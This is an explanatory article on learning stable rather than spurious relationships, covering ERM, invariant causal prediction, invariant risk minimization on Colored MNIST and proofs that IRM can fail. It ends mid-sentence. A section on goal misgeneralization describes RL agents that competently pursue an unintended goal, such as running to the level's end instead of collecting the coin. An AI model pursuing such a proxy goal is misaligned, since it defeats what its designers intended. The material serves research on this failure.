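# Invariant, distributionally robust and causal learning: the attempts to make models learn stable relationships, and how they fared against ordinary training

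## Spurious and stable relationships

In supervised machine learning, a model learns to predict a label from an input by fitting labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the animal in each. The model can learn any regularity that helps it fit these examples, even one that doesn't hold elsewhere. Researchers call the link between an input feature and the label spurious if it holds in the training data but changes under other conditions, and stable, or invariant, if it stays the same in every condition they consider. Several families of methods try to make models learn only the stable links.

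The usual example is a classifier for cows and camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can classify nearly all of them correctly by separating green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The thought experiment is based on real photographs, which *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes testing with a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but for a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no cow.

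Beery and her co-authors also measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave fixed in one place. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the surroundings mattered, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at the original ones. Cropping doesn't remove differences in lighting and camera type between sites.

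### Ordinary training and the worst environment

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that scores how far a prediction lies from the true label, ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The formula does not record where an example came from, and standard practice discards that information too. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from it, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the two sets more alike but destroys the evidence about what is stable across writers.

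An environment is a set of data collected under one condition, such as one hospital, one camera or one year. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries, but grass does not, and the difference between 80% and 90% is the only sign in the data that grass is unreliable.

Writing $R^e(f)$ for the expected loss of model $f$ in environment $e$, the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) objective is to make the worst case as good as possible:

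$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment the model might meet, and the training data cover only a few of them. Arjovsky (2019) concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that a maximum is a crude measure. One environment may dominate it just by being noisier than the others, and someone who knew how likely each environment was might prefer an average. If the test environments come from the same pool as the training ones, the goal is good average performance, and nothing else is known, then ERM is essentially the best available method.

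He acknowledges that with unlimited data, ERM would settle on shape in the cow example, because shape matches the label every time and grass only 90% of the time. The failure occurs only when data is scarce relative to the size of the network. Many different models then fit the training set perfectly, and training tends to find one that uses the simpler cue, often the landscape.

### Two kinds of shift

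The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can differ between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey, calls a change in $P(X)$ alone covariate shift and a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ concept shift. If a clinic begins to see older patients but the risk at each age stays the same, the change is a covariate shift, and a model that already has the right risk for each age needs no correction.

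Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved that intuition formally in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Maximum likelihood estimation is ERM with the negative log-probability of the label as the loss. They showed that, under covariate shift, no algorithm beats it by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even though it uses only the training data. Its excess error on the new distribution shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/n$, where the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information the training and new inputs provide about the model's parameters. A bad mismatch between the matrices increases the number of examples needed but doesn't change the solution that training converges to.

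The theorem assumes that the true $P(Y \mid X)$ is in the model class. A straight line fitted to a curve breaks this assumption: it follows the curve only where the training inputs are dense, so the best line changes when the inputs shift. Ge and colleagues found that in such misspecified cases plain maximum likelihood is no longer optimal, but weighting the training examples towards the new distribution can be.

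So a change in the inputs can reduce accuracy, but it is no reason to drop a feature from a well-specified model. A feature becomes spurious when the distribution of the label *given that feature* changes, so it is important to specify what is being conditioned on. The label hardly varies between countries given the whole photograph, since a person would call the animal a cow on grass or on sand, but it varies a good deal given only the background. The same change in the mix of photographs is therefore a covariate shift for a model that uses the whole picture and a broken relationship for one that relies on the background. The literature often blurs this distinction. For example, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, treats reliance on spurious features as a symptom of covariate shift.

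Arjovsky and colleagues concede that their own method may be unnecessary when people label images by looking at them. $P(Y \mid X)$ is then likely to be stable, and ERM has a good chance of succeeding if it has enough data and capacity. ERM is less likely to succeed when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result for an X-ray image. Neither heading fits well when no training picture shows a beach, because there is then no $P(Y \mid X)$ for beaches to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is ill-defined in such cases.

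### Causes and interventions

Researchers use the theory of causation to define which relationships should stay the same when the environment changes. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Every intervention produces a new distribution over the same variables, and so a new environment.

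Arjovsky gives an example with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \beta(e)\,Y + N_2,$$

where the three noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One can think of $X_1$ as a dose, $Y$ as the severity of the reaction, and $X_2$ as the reading on a meter whose calibration $\beta(e)$ differs from laboratory to laboratory. The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two. In the training data $\beta$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

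The predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment, because it misses only the noise in $Y$. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, ERM lowers the average training error to about 0.18 by also using $X_2$. Its least-squares weights, $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$, solve $a + 15b = 1$ and $15a + 501b = 30$, which gives $a \approx 0.18$ and $b \approx 0.05$. In a new laboratory with $\beta = -200$, the same weights produce an error of about 277.

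The instability of the weight on $X_2$ was visible in the training data. When the regression is fitted to each environment separately, that weight is $\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, or roughly 0.10 in one and 0.05 in the other, whereas a regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both.

$X_1$ is stable because of its place in the equations. In general $Y = f(\text{direct causes}, N_Y)$, with $N_Y$ independent of the direct causes. When those causes are fixed at some value $x$, $Y$ has the distribution of $f(x, N_Y)$. An intervention on any variable other than $Y$ may change how often $x$ occurs, but it changes neither $f$ nor $N_Y$, so the distribution of $Y$ given $x$ stays the same. This argument does not apply to $X_2$. By Bayes' rule, $P(Y \mid X_2)$ is proportional to $P(X_2 \mid Y)\,P(Y)$. Recalibrating the meter changes $P(X_2 \mid Y)$, and changing the range of doses changes $P(Y)$.

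The guarantee applies to the full set of direct causes of $Y$. If one of them is missing, or is replaced by a more remote cause, an intervention on the missing variable can break the relationship. The guarantee also does not hold if the intervention acts on $Y$ itself.

Restricting a model to direct causes can make its predictions worse. If $\beta$ never leaves the range from 10 to 20, the ERM predictor is far better than $X_1$ alone, and whether to discard $X_2$ depends entirely on how wide a set of environments one wants to guard against. In simulations in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), keeping a certain covariate lowered the error when another variable shifted, while dropping it lowered the error when the covariate itself shifted by a large amount. The observed covariates had the same distribution in both cases, so it was impossible to tell from the new inputs alone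 which predictor to use.

### A test for invariance

If direct causes give stable predictions, one can look for causes by looking for stability. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure now known as invariant causal prediction. The procedure regresses the label on each subset of the input variables and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals are the same in all environments. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

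The true set of direct causes passes the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen significance level. When it passes, the intersection taken in the last step contains only direct causes. The chance of wrongly naming a variable as a cause is therefore at most $\alpha$, whatever the environments are.

The procedure is safe but may identify few causes, as the dose-and-meter example shows. With $\beta$ at 10 and 20, the subsets $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ fail because their coefficients change between environments, and $\{X_1\}$ passes. But the empty set also passes, since $Y$ on its own has the same distribution in both environments, so the intersection is empty and the procedure identifies no causes. Adding an environment with a different spread of doses changes the distribution of $Y$ and rules out the empty set, which leaves $X_1$. Peters and colleagues proved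 that, in linear Gaussian models, a separate intervention on each variable other than the label is enough to identify all the direct causes.

In their simulations across 100 randomly generated settings, invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every rival method had error rates reaching 40% or more. However, it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the settings, against 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

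The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so thirty variables give more than a billion. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and his co-authors first narrowed the field to ten candidate causes per gene and then tried subsets of at most three. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the amount of computation and to the method's reliance on linear models, but their more basic objection is that pixels are the wrong variables. The causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. No subset of pixels amounts to "the shape of a cow", so a search over subsets can't find it.

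Researchers have tried three families of methods to make better use of such data. Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and his co-authors, trains a network to represent the input so that the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The hope is that the representation will leave out a cue like grass, because the best way to use it differs between environments.

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst loss over a set of distributions instead of the average loss. In its group version, the set consists of labelled groups within the training data. The method protects against shifts to distributions within the set or between its members. Arjovsky shows that in the dose-and-meter example it would still put a large weight on the meter, which predicts well in both training environments.

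Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying causal variables, and the links between them, from raw data such as images. If it worked, it would supply the meaningful variables that invariant causal prediction requires as input.

### From classifiers to agents

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin yields reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it and competently made their way to the right-hand end.

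The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent learned the goal that was apparently easier. Any feature that accompanies reward during training can become an agent's target in this way, much as a classifier can learn to use grass to recognise cows. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels, a familiar kind of remedy, greatly reduced the failure. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

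Langosco and his co-authors call the failure *goal misgeneralization* when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to optimize something other than the intended objective. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and the observed behaviour is more probable under the goal-directed explanation.

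Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and require that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following the partner and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

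The agent's competence and apparent aim don't determine how poorly it must perform before the term applies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and his co-authors define goal-directedness formally but don't say what counts as low reward.

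## Invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a network instead of searching over subsets of variables. They motivated the method with a three-variable problem solvable by hand, proved a guarantee for linear models, and then tested it on coloured handwritten digits.

### A cause, an effect and a change of noise

The paper's Example 1 resembles the dose-and-meter example, but here the meter keeps its calibration and the amount of noise changes:

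$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best least-squares predictors in each environment are as follows.

| Regression on | Weights, $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights, $\sigma^2=20$ | Squared error in each |
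|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments, and it is by far the least accurate. In the first environment its squared error is 10, compared with about 0.91 for the regression on both variables. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments puts weights of about 0.06 on $X_1$ and 0.94 on $X_2$, and has an average error of 0.94.

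Using $X_1$ alone, with an error ten or twenty times larger than that of ERM, is worthwhile only if the environments can vary widely. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and any noise variance for $Y$ up to a fixed maximum. If someone holds $X_2$ at one million, the ERM predictor's squared error is close to $10^{12}$, while the error from using $X_1$ alone stays at $\sigma^2$. Only the predictor that uses just the cause has a finite worst-case error across all the allowed environments. Under milder changes, such as varying only $\sigma^2$, the ERM predictor is more accurate at every value above roughly 0.88, including values far outside the training range.

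Some older methods also fail on Example 1. Invariant causal prediction rejects the correct answer, because the residuals from $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Many domain adaptation methods, which carry a model from one environment to another, train a representation whose distribution is the same in both. This also rules out $X_1$, because its variance changes.

Matching feature distributions across environments can hurt accuracy even when there is no spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which 50% of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier built on matched features has to predict "positive" equally often in both, so if it is right about the first environment, it must be wrong about many examples in the second. They put its accuracy in the second at no more than 20%, which appears to be an error, since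 those proportions allow up to 60%. Ordinary training on the first environment would have produced a classifier that also worked in the second.

### The two-level problem

Let $\Phi$ be the representation, a function that turns an input into features, and let $w$ be a classifier that turns features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues say that $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* if a single $w$ minimizes the loss in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features, so $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$ must be the same in any two environments where the feature value $h$ occurs.

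IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that meets this requirement in the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$. It chooses $\Phi$ and $w$ to make the total training loss

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

as small as possible, but it allows only those pairs in which no other classifier $w'$ does better on the same features in any training environment $e$:

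$$R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ge R^e(w \circ \Phi) \;\; \text{for every } w' \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

In each environment, $w$ must therefore solve a minimization problem of its own, so checking one candidate $\Phi$ would require training a separate classifier to completion in each environment and comparing the results. Because a network's representation changes at every training step, this check would have to be repeated each time. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids these separate minimizations.

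### From the constraint to a penalty

A first step is to replace the hard constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$. Training then minimizes the sum of $R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$ over the training environments, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

Example 1 shows why the obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, fails. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales the effect $X_2$, and the classifier $w=(1,0)$, which ignores the second feature. In the environment with $\sigma^2=10$, the best classifier is $(0.09,\; 0.91/c)$, because a small $c$ has to be offset by a large weight. The squared distance is then $0.83\,(1+1/c^2)$, which is 1.7 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$, and grows without limit as $c$ approaches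 zero. At $c=0$, the invariant solution, the penalty drops to zero. Since the penalty falls as $c$ gets larger, gradient descent would move away from the invariant solution.

The trouble comes from a matrix inverse in the formula for the best least-squares classifier. Multiplying it out leaves a measure of how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the optimum:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2.$$

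In the same example this equals $100c^2$, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at $c=0$. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

Training could still shrink the penalty toward zero without making the model any more invariant, because halving every feature and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but divides $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ by four. Fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$ prevents this, with no loss of generality, since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$.

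Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear models a single number is enough. A linear predictor $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in each of them. The left-hand side is the derivative of the loss when one multiplies all the predictions by a number $w$ and evaluates at $w=1$. They therefore set $w=1.0$ and let $\Phi$ be the whole network, output included:

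$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big). \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

The gradient is nonzero in any environment where scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss. This form of the penalty also works with losses other than squared error. In practice, one estimates the penalty by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches, because squaring the gradient from one batch would count its sampling noise as a violation of invariance.

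Applied to Example 1, the condition picks out the right predictor. For $aX_1 + bX_2$, a zero gradient means

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] = b^2.$$

The right-hand side is the same in both environments, but the left-hand side doubles when $\sigma^2$ goes from 10 to 20. Both sides must therefore be zero, which gives $b=0$ and either $a=0$ or $a=1$. The first solution always predicts zero, and the second is the causal predictor, which has the lower ordinary loss. With only one environment, the equation would have a curve of solutions.

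The result depends on $\lambda$ being large. The summed loss is 30 for the causal predictor and 1.9 for the ERM predictor. The ERM predictor's summed penalty is about 0.69, so the causal predictor can have the lower penalized loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 41. The derivation doesn't give a value of $\lambda$ for a new problem.

Testing invariance only against linear classifiers also weakens IRMv1. A representation that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, whatever the labels are, so the loss term has to exclude it. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both a low loss and a low penalty, and later papers constructed some that do. The objective is non-convex even for linear models, so the solution can depend on where training starts.

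### How many environments the guarantee needs

Low loss and a small penalty in the training environments are useful only if the invariance also holds in new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it does in a linear setting, where the label is a linear function of hidden variables $Z_1$ plus independent noise with mean zero. The observed input $X$ has $d$ components and is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other hidden variables $Z_2$, which may correlate with $Z_1$ and the noise in any way. $Z_1$ must be recoverable from $X$.

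Suppose a representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of the input, elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments. If there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them, and they are diverse enough, the same predictor is invariant in every environment. With 100 input components, a representation of rank 50 needs 53 environments, one of rank 10 needs 101, and one of rank 1 needs 200.

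The proof works by counting dimensions. If the predictor differs from the true invariant one, each environment supplies a vector that $\Phi$ must send to zero. Diverse environments supply vectors that span more than $d-r$ dimensions, but a representation of rank $r$ can send only $d-r$ dimensions to zero, so no such predictor exists. The diversity condition, called "linear general position", fails only for a vanishingly small set of possible covariances. Two random halves of one dataset would fail it because they follow the same distribution.

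This guarantee goes further than the one for invariant causal prediction in some respects. It doesn't require Gaussian data, a causal graph over the observed variables or any particular type of intervention, and it covers inputs that scramble causes and effects together. But it assumes that a linear invariance exists, and it applies only to exact solutions computed from unlimited data. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent on IRMv1 would find one.

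On synthetic data, IRM worked with far fewer environments than the theorem requires. Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged Example 1 to ten causes and ten effects, and in some versions added hidden confounders or scrambled the inputs. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three environments. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

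They had no comparable theorem for neural networks. They expected each environment to remove some freedom from the set of solutions, as in the linear case, but couldn't state a suitable diversity condition and prove that it nearly always holds. Arjovsky's thesis contains a nonlinear version that assumes the condition, and he calls it "mostly illustrative". It requires at least $q/p$ environments for a model with $q$ parameters and $p$ features. The network in the Colored MNIST experiment has roughly 306,000 parameters and a single output ($p = 1$), so it would need about 306,000 environments, while the experiment has two.

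Arjovsky proved that two environments can suffice in a narrower family of problems, which includes Colored MNIST. In these problems the label is binary, and a hidden discrete cause and a hidden binary effect can both be recovered exactly from the input. However, the theorem requires the expected label given the features to match exactly across environments, which is a stronger condition than the IRMv1 penalty enforces.

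### Coloured digits

Colored MNIST is a binary classification task built from the MNIST handwritten digits, with colour in the role that grass plays for cows. Arjovsky and colleagues made each example in three steps:

1. They assigned a preliminary label of 0 to the digits 0–4 and of 1 to the digits 5–9.
2. They flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. They set a colour code equal to the final label, flipped the code with probability $p^e$, and coloured the digit red for a code of 1 and green for 0.

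The probability $p^e$ is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. A classifier that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in all three. One that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

Using colour violates the IRM constraint because the best way to use it differs between the training environments. A red digit has label 1 with probability of about 0.8 in the first and 0.9 in the second, or log-odds of 1.39 and 2.20, and no single classifier can output both. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 (log-odds of 1.10) in all three environments, so the same shape-based classifier is optimal in each.

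A classifier that uses only colour does best across both environments by treating colour as right 85% of the time. Scaling up its outputs would then raise the loss in the first environment and lower it in the second, with gradients of $+0.087$ and $-0.087$. The squares of these gradients sum to a penalty of 0.015. The colour classifier's cross-entropy, summed over both environments, is 0.28 lower than that of a classifier that uses only shape, so the shape classifier has the lower penalized loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. $\lambda$ may need to be higher still for the shape classifier to beat predictors that use both cues.

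Arjovsky's thesis gives accuracies averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

One version of the original paper has slightly different figures, such as 14.56% for ERM and 66.10% for IRM in the test.

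ERM does far worse than chance at test time because it relies mostly on colour. It scores 17.1%, whereas relying on colour alone would give 10%, so it makes some use of shape. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the highest average any classifier could reach on fresh data from the training environments, so it has presumably fitted some of the random label flips.

IRM's accuracy is nearly 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training and almost 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy is still six points below that of the grayscale model, which cannot use colour because the experimenters removed it beforehand. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each output value, the IRM model's curves for the different environments were closer together than ERM's but diverged at extreme outputs. They suspected that there were too few examples there to estimate the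 difference. Some of the curves also rose and then fell, which no linear classifier can represent, and in his thesis Arjovsky concludes that the gradient penalty is "likely very suboptimal".

In Colored MNIST, the mix of digits and the proportion of positive labels are the same in all three environments. As Arjovsky points out, a domain adaptation method that matches the distribution of features within each label could therefore, in principle, do as well as IRM. That method would fail if the mix of digits changed.

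### The choice of penalty weight

For the synthetic data, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of the three training environments to choose $\lambda$. Their paper doesn't explain how they chose it for Colored MNIST. The code in its appendix covers only Example 1, where it multiplies the ordinary loss by $10^{-5}$ and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 100,000.

According to *Fishr* (2021), which introduced another invariance method and reused the IRM set-up, the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials. The search gave a penalty weight of 91,257.18613115903, which takes effect after 190 of the 501 training steps. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) instead attributes a weight of $10^6$ to the original work, with the same 190 steps of warm-up. The long decimal looks much more like the output of a random search than $10^6$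 does.

The warm-up itself matters. In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a programmer tried to reproduce the method before finding the original code and could not get training to run stably. The original code starts with no penalty and then jumps straight to the full weight, and the programmer came to think that the important thing was to begin training as ERM.

The search's selection criterion matters more for the comparison with ERM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues kept the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* environments, and that they picked ERM's settings arbitrarily. The 66.9% figure therefore shows that some setting of IRMv1 can make a network rely mainly on shape, but not that someone could have found that setting without labelled examples from the test environment.

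ERM's untuned settings don't explain the whole difference. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also describes rerunning Colored MNIST 100 times with squared loss and random settings, and IRMv1 still easily beat ERM on test loss. But choosing among those models by their results in the training environments would have selected one that did notably worse on the test set than a predictor that ignores its input.

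This is hard to avoid on Colored MNIST because colour is the better cue in both training environments. A model that uses colour will score higher on held-out data from those environments (up to 85% accuracy) than one that uses shape (at most 75%). Holding out a whole environment doesn't help, because it leaves only one for training, and a single environment contains no evidence that colour is unreliable. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) nevertheless describes experiments that chose the weight on held-out training data, from four candidates between 10,000 and 100,000. All four are far above 19, so the range already excluded anything close to ERM.

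Using test data to choose settings has remained normal for Colored MNIST. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) calls this practice the standard for the task and "quite difficult to avoid", and acknowledges that even the ranges of candidate settings were chosen by looking at test performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the statement. The experiments in *DivIL* (2025) reuse the exact penalty weight from the original 2019 search, which used the test environment to choose it. DomainBed, a test suite released after IRM, measured how much of IRM's advantage remains under other selection rules.

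### Labels that people assign

The IRM paper closes with a conversation between two graduate students, Eric and Irma, whose names echo ERM and IRM. The concession that ERM should do well on images that people label comes from this conversation. Eric explains that several annotators often judge each image to make the label as close to deterministic as possible. Irma concludes that this "explains why ERM is so good at supervised learning". Eric adds that when some model in the class makes no errors, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for an invariant predictor, although it could take data from a great many environments.

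This concession does not cover Colored MNIST, because of the 25% label noise. Without the flips in the second step, shape would predict the label almost perfectly and colour would still be right only 80% or 90% of the time, so ERM with enough data should not favour colour. With the flips, colour is the more accurate cue in training, and more data of the same kind would not change that. The concession does cover the cow on the beach, since a person labels the photograph and the network fails for lack of data. The paper's opening example and its main experiment illustrate different failures, so success on coloured digits is weak evidence that IRM would fix the cow classifier.

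Eric and Irma argue that invariance could help when data is scarce. Their example has half as many samples as input dimensions, and predicting the label takes very large weights if the model uses the label's cause but very small ones if it uses an effect. Many solutions fit the training data, and standard training tends towards the one with the smallest weights, which uses the effect. Arjovsky expects invariance to help if the spurious link takes less data to estimate than the real one, since a method could then detect that the spurious link varies and discard it. He offers no experiment on natural photographs to support this.

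IRM can do worse than ERM when the model is too simple. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the only invariant *linear* predictor outputs zero for every input, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$. For such problems, Eric would use cross-validation to lower the penalty weight and "fall back to good old ERM".

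## Proofs that invariant risk minimization can fail

With a suitable penalty weight, IRMv1 learns a classifier on Colored MNIST that relies mainly on shape. Three theoretical papers that followed within two years examined whether IRM would find the right predictor more generally. Two contain simple problems in which IRM or IRMv1 selects the wrong predictor even with unlimited data, and the third identifies the kinds of shift for which IRM has an advantage over ERM.

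### Fewer environments than unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which hidden features depend on the label. The label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and

$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ vary. The learner receives only $x$, a mixture from which both sets of features can in principle be recovered.

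When $f$ is linear and the learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments, the outcome depends on whether $E$ exceeds $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the environmental features. If $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing the IRM objective selects it over that predictor.

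For example, suppose the two values of the label $y$ are equally common, and an invariant feature has mean $0.5y$ and variance 1. Two environmental features also have variance 1, with means $(y,0)$ in one training environment and $(0,y)$ in the other. Each environmental feature carries information about the label in only one environment, but their sum has mean $y$ and variance 2 in both. The best way to use the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so the IRM constraint doesn't exclude the sum.

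| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in a new environment with mean $(-1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the invariant feature | 69% | 69% |
| Sign of the sum of the environmental features | 76% | 8% |
| Sign of the sum of all three features | 81% | 19% |

IRM and ERM both yield the last predictor. The two environmental features are symmetric in the example, so logistic regression on the pooled data gives them equal weights, and the best classifier that weights them equally adds up all three features. No linear predictor has a lower training loss, and this one also meets the IRM constraint.

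The general proof uses a direction $p$ for which $p^\top \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$ has the same value in every training environment. The best weight on the feature $p^\top z_e$ is then the same everywhere, even though that feature is built entirely from unstable features. Such a direction exists if there are no more environments than environmental features and the environments' means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. In the small case, a third environment (also with variance 1) would rule out the sum unless its mean lay on the line through the other two means.

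Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires more environments as the number of input components, such as the pixels in an image, grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold depends only on the number of environmental features, and they also proved what happens with fewer environments than the threshold. They thought real problems were unlikely to have enough. Colour is the only unstable feature in Colored MNIST, so its two training environments are enough by this count, although the digits don't follow the Gaussian model.

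### Invariant on the training data only

For a nonlinear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues studied the penalized objective and constructed a predictor that behaves differently away from the training data. They drew a ball around the environmental mean of each class in each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all the corresponding samples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor is the same as ERM's.

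When all the environmental variances are 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

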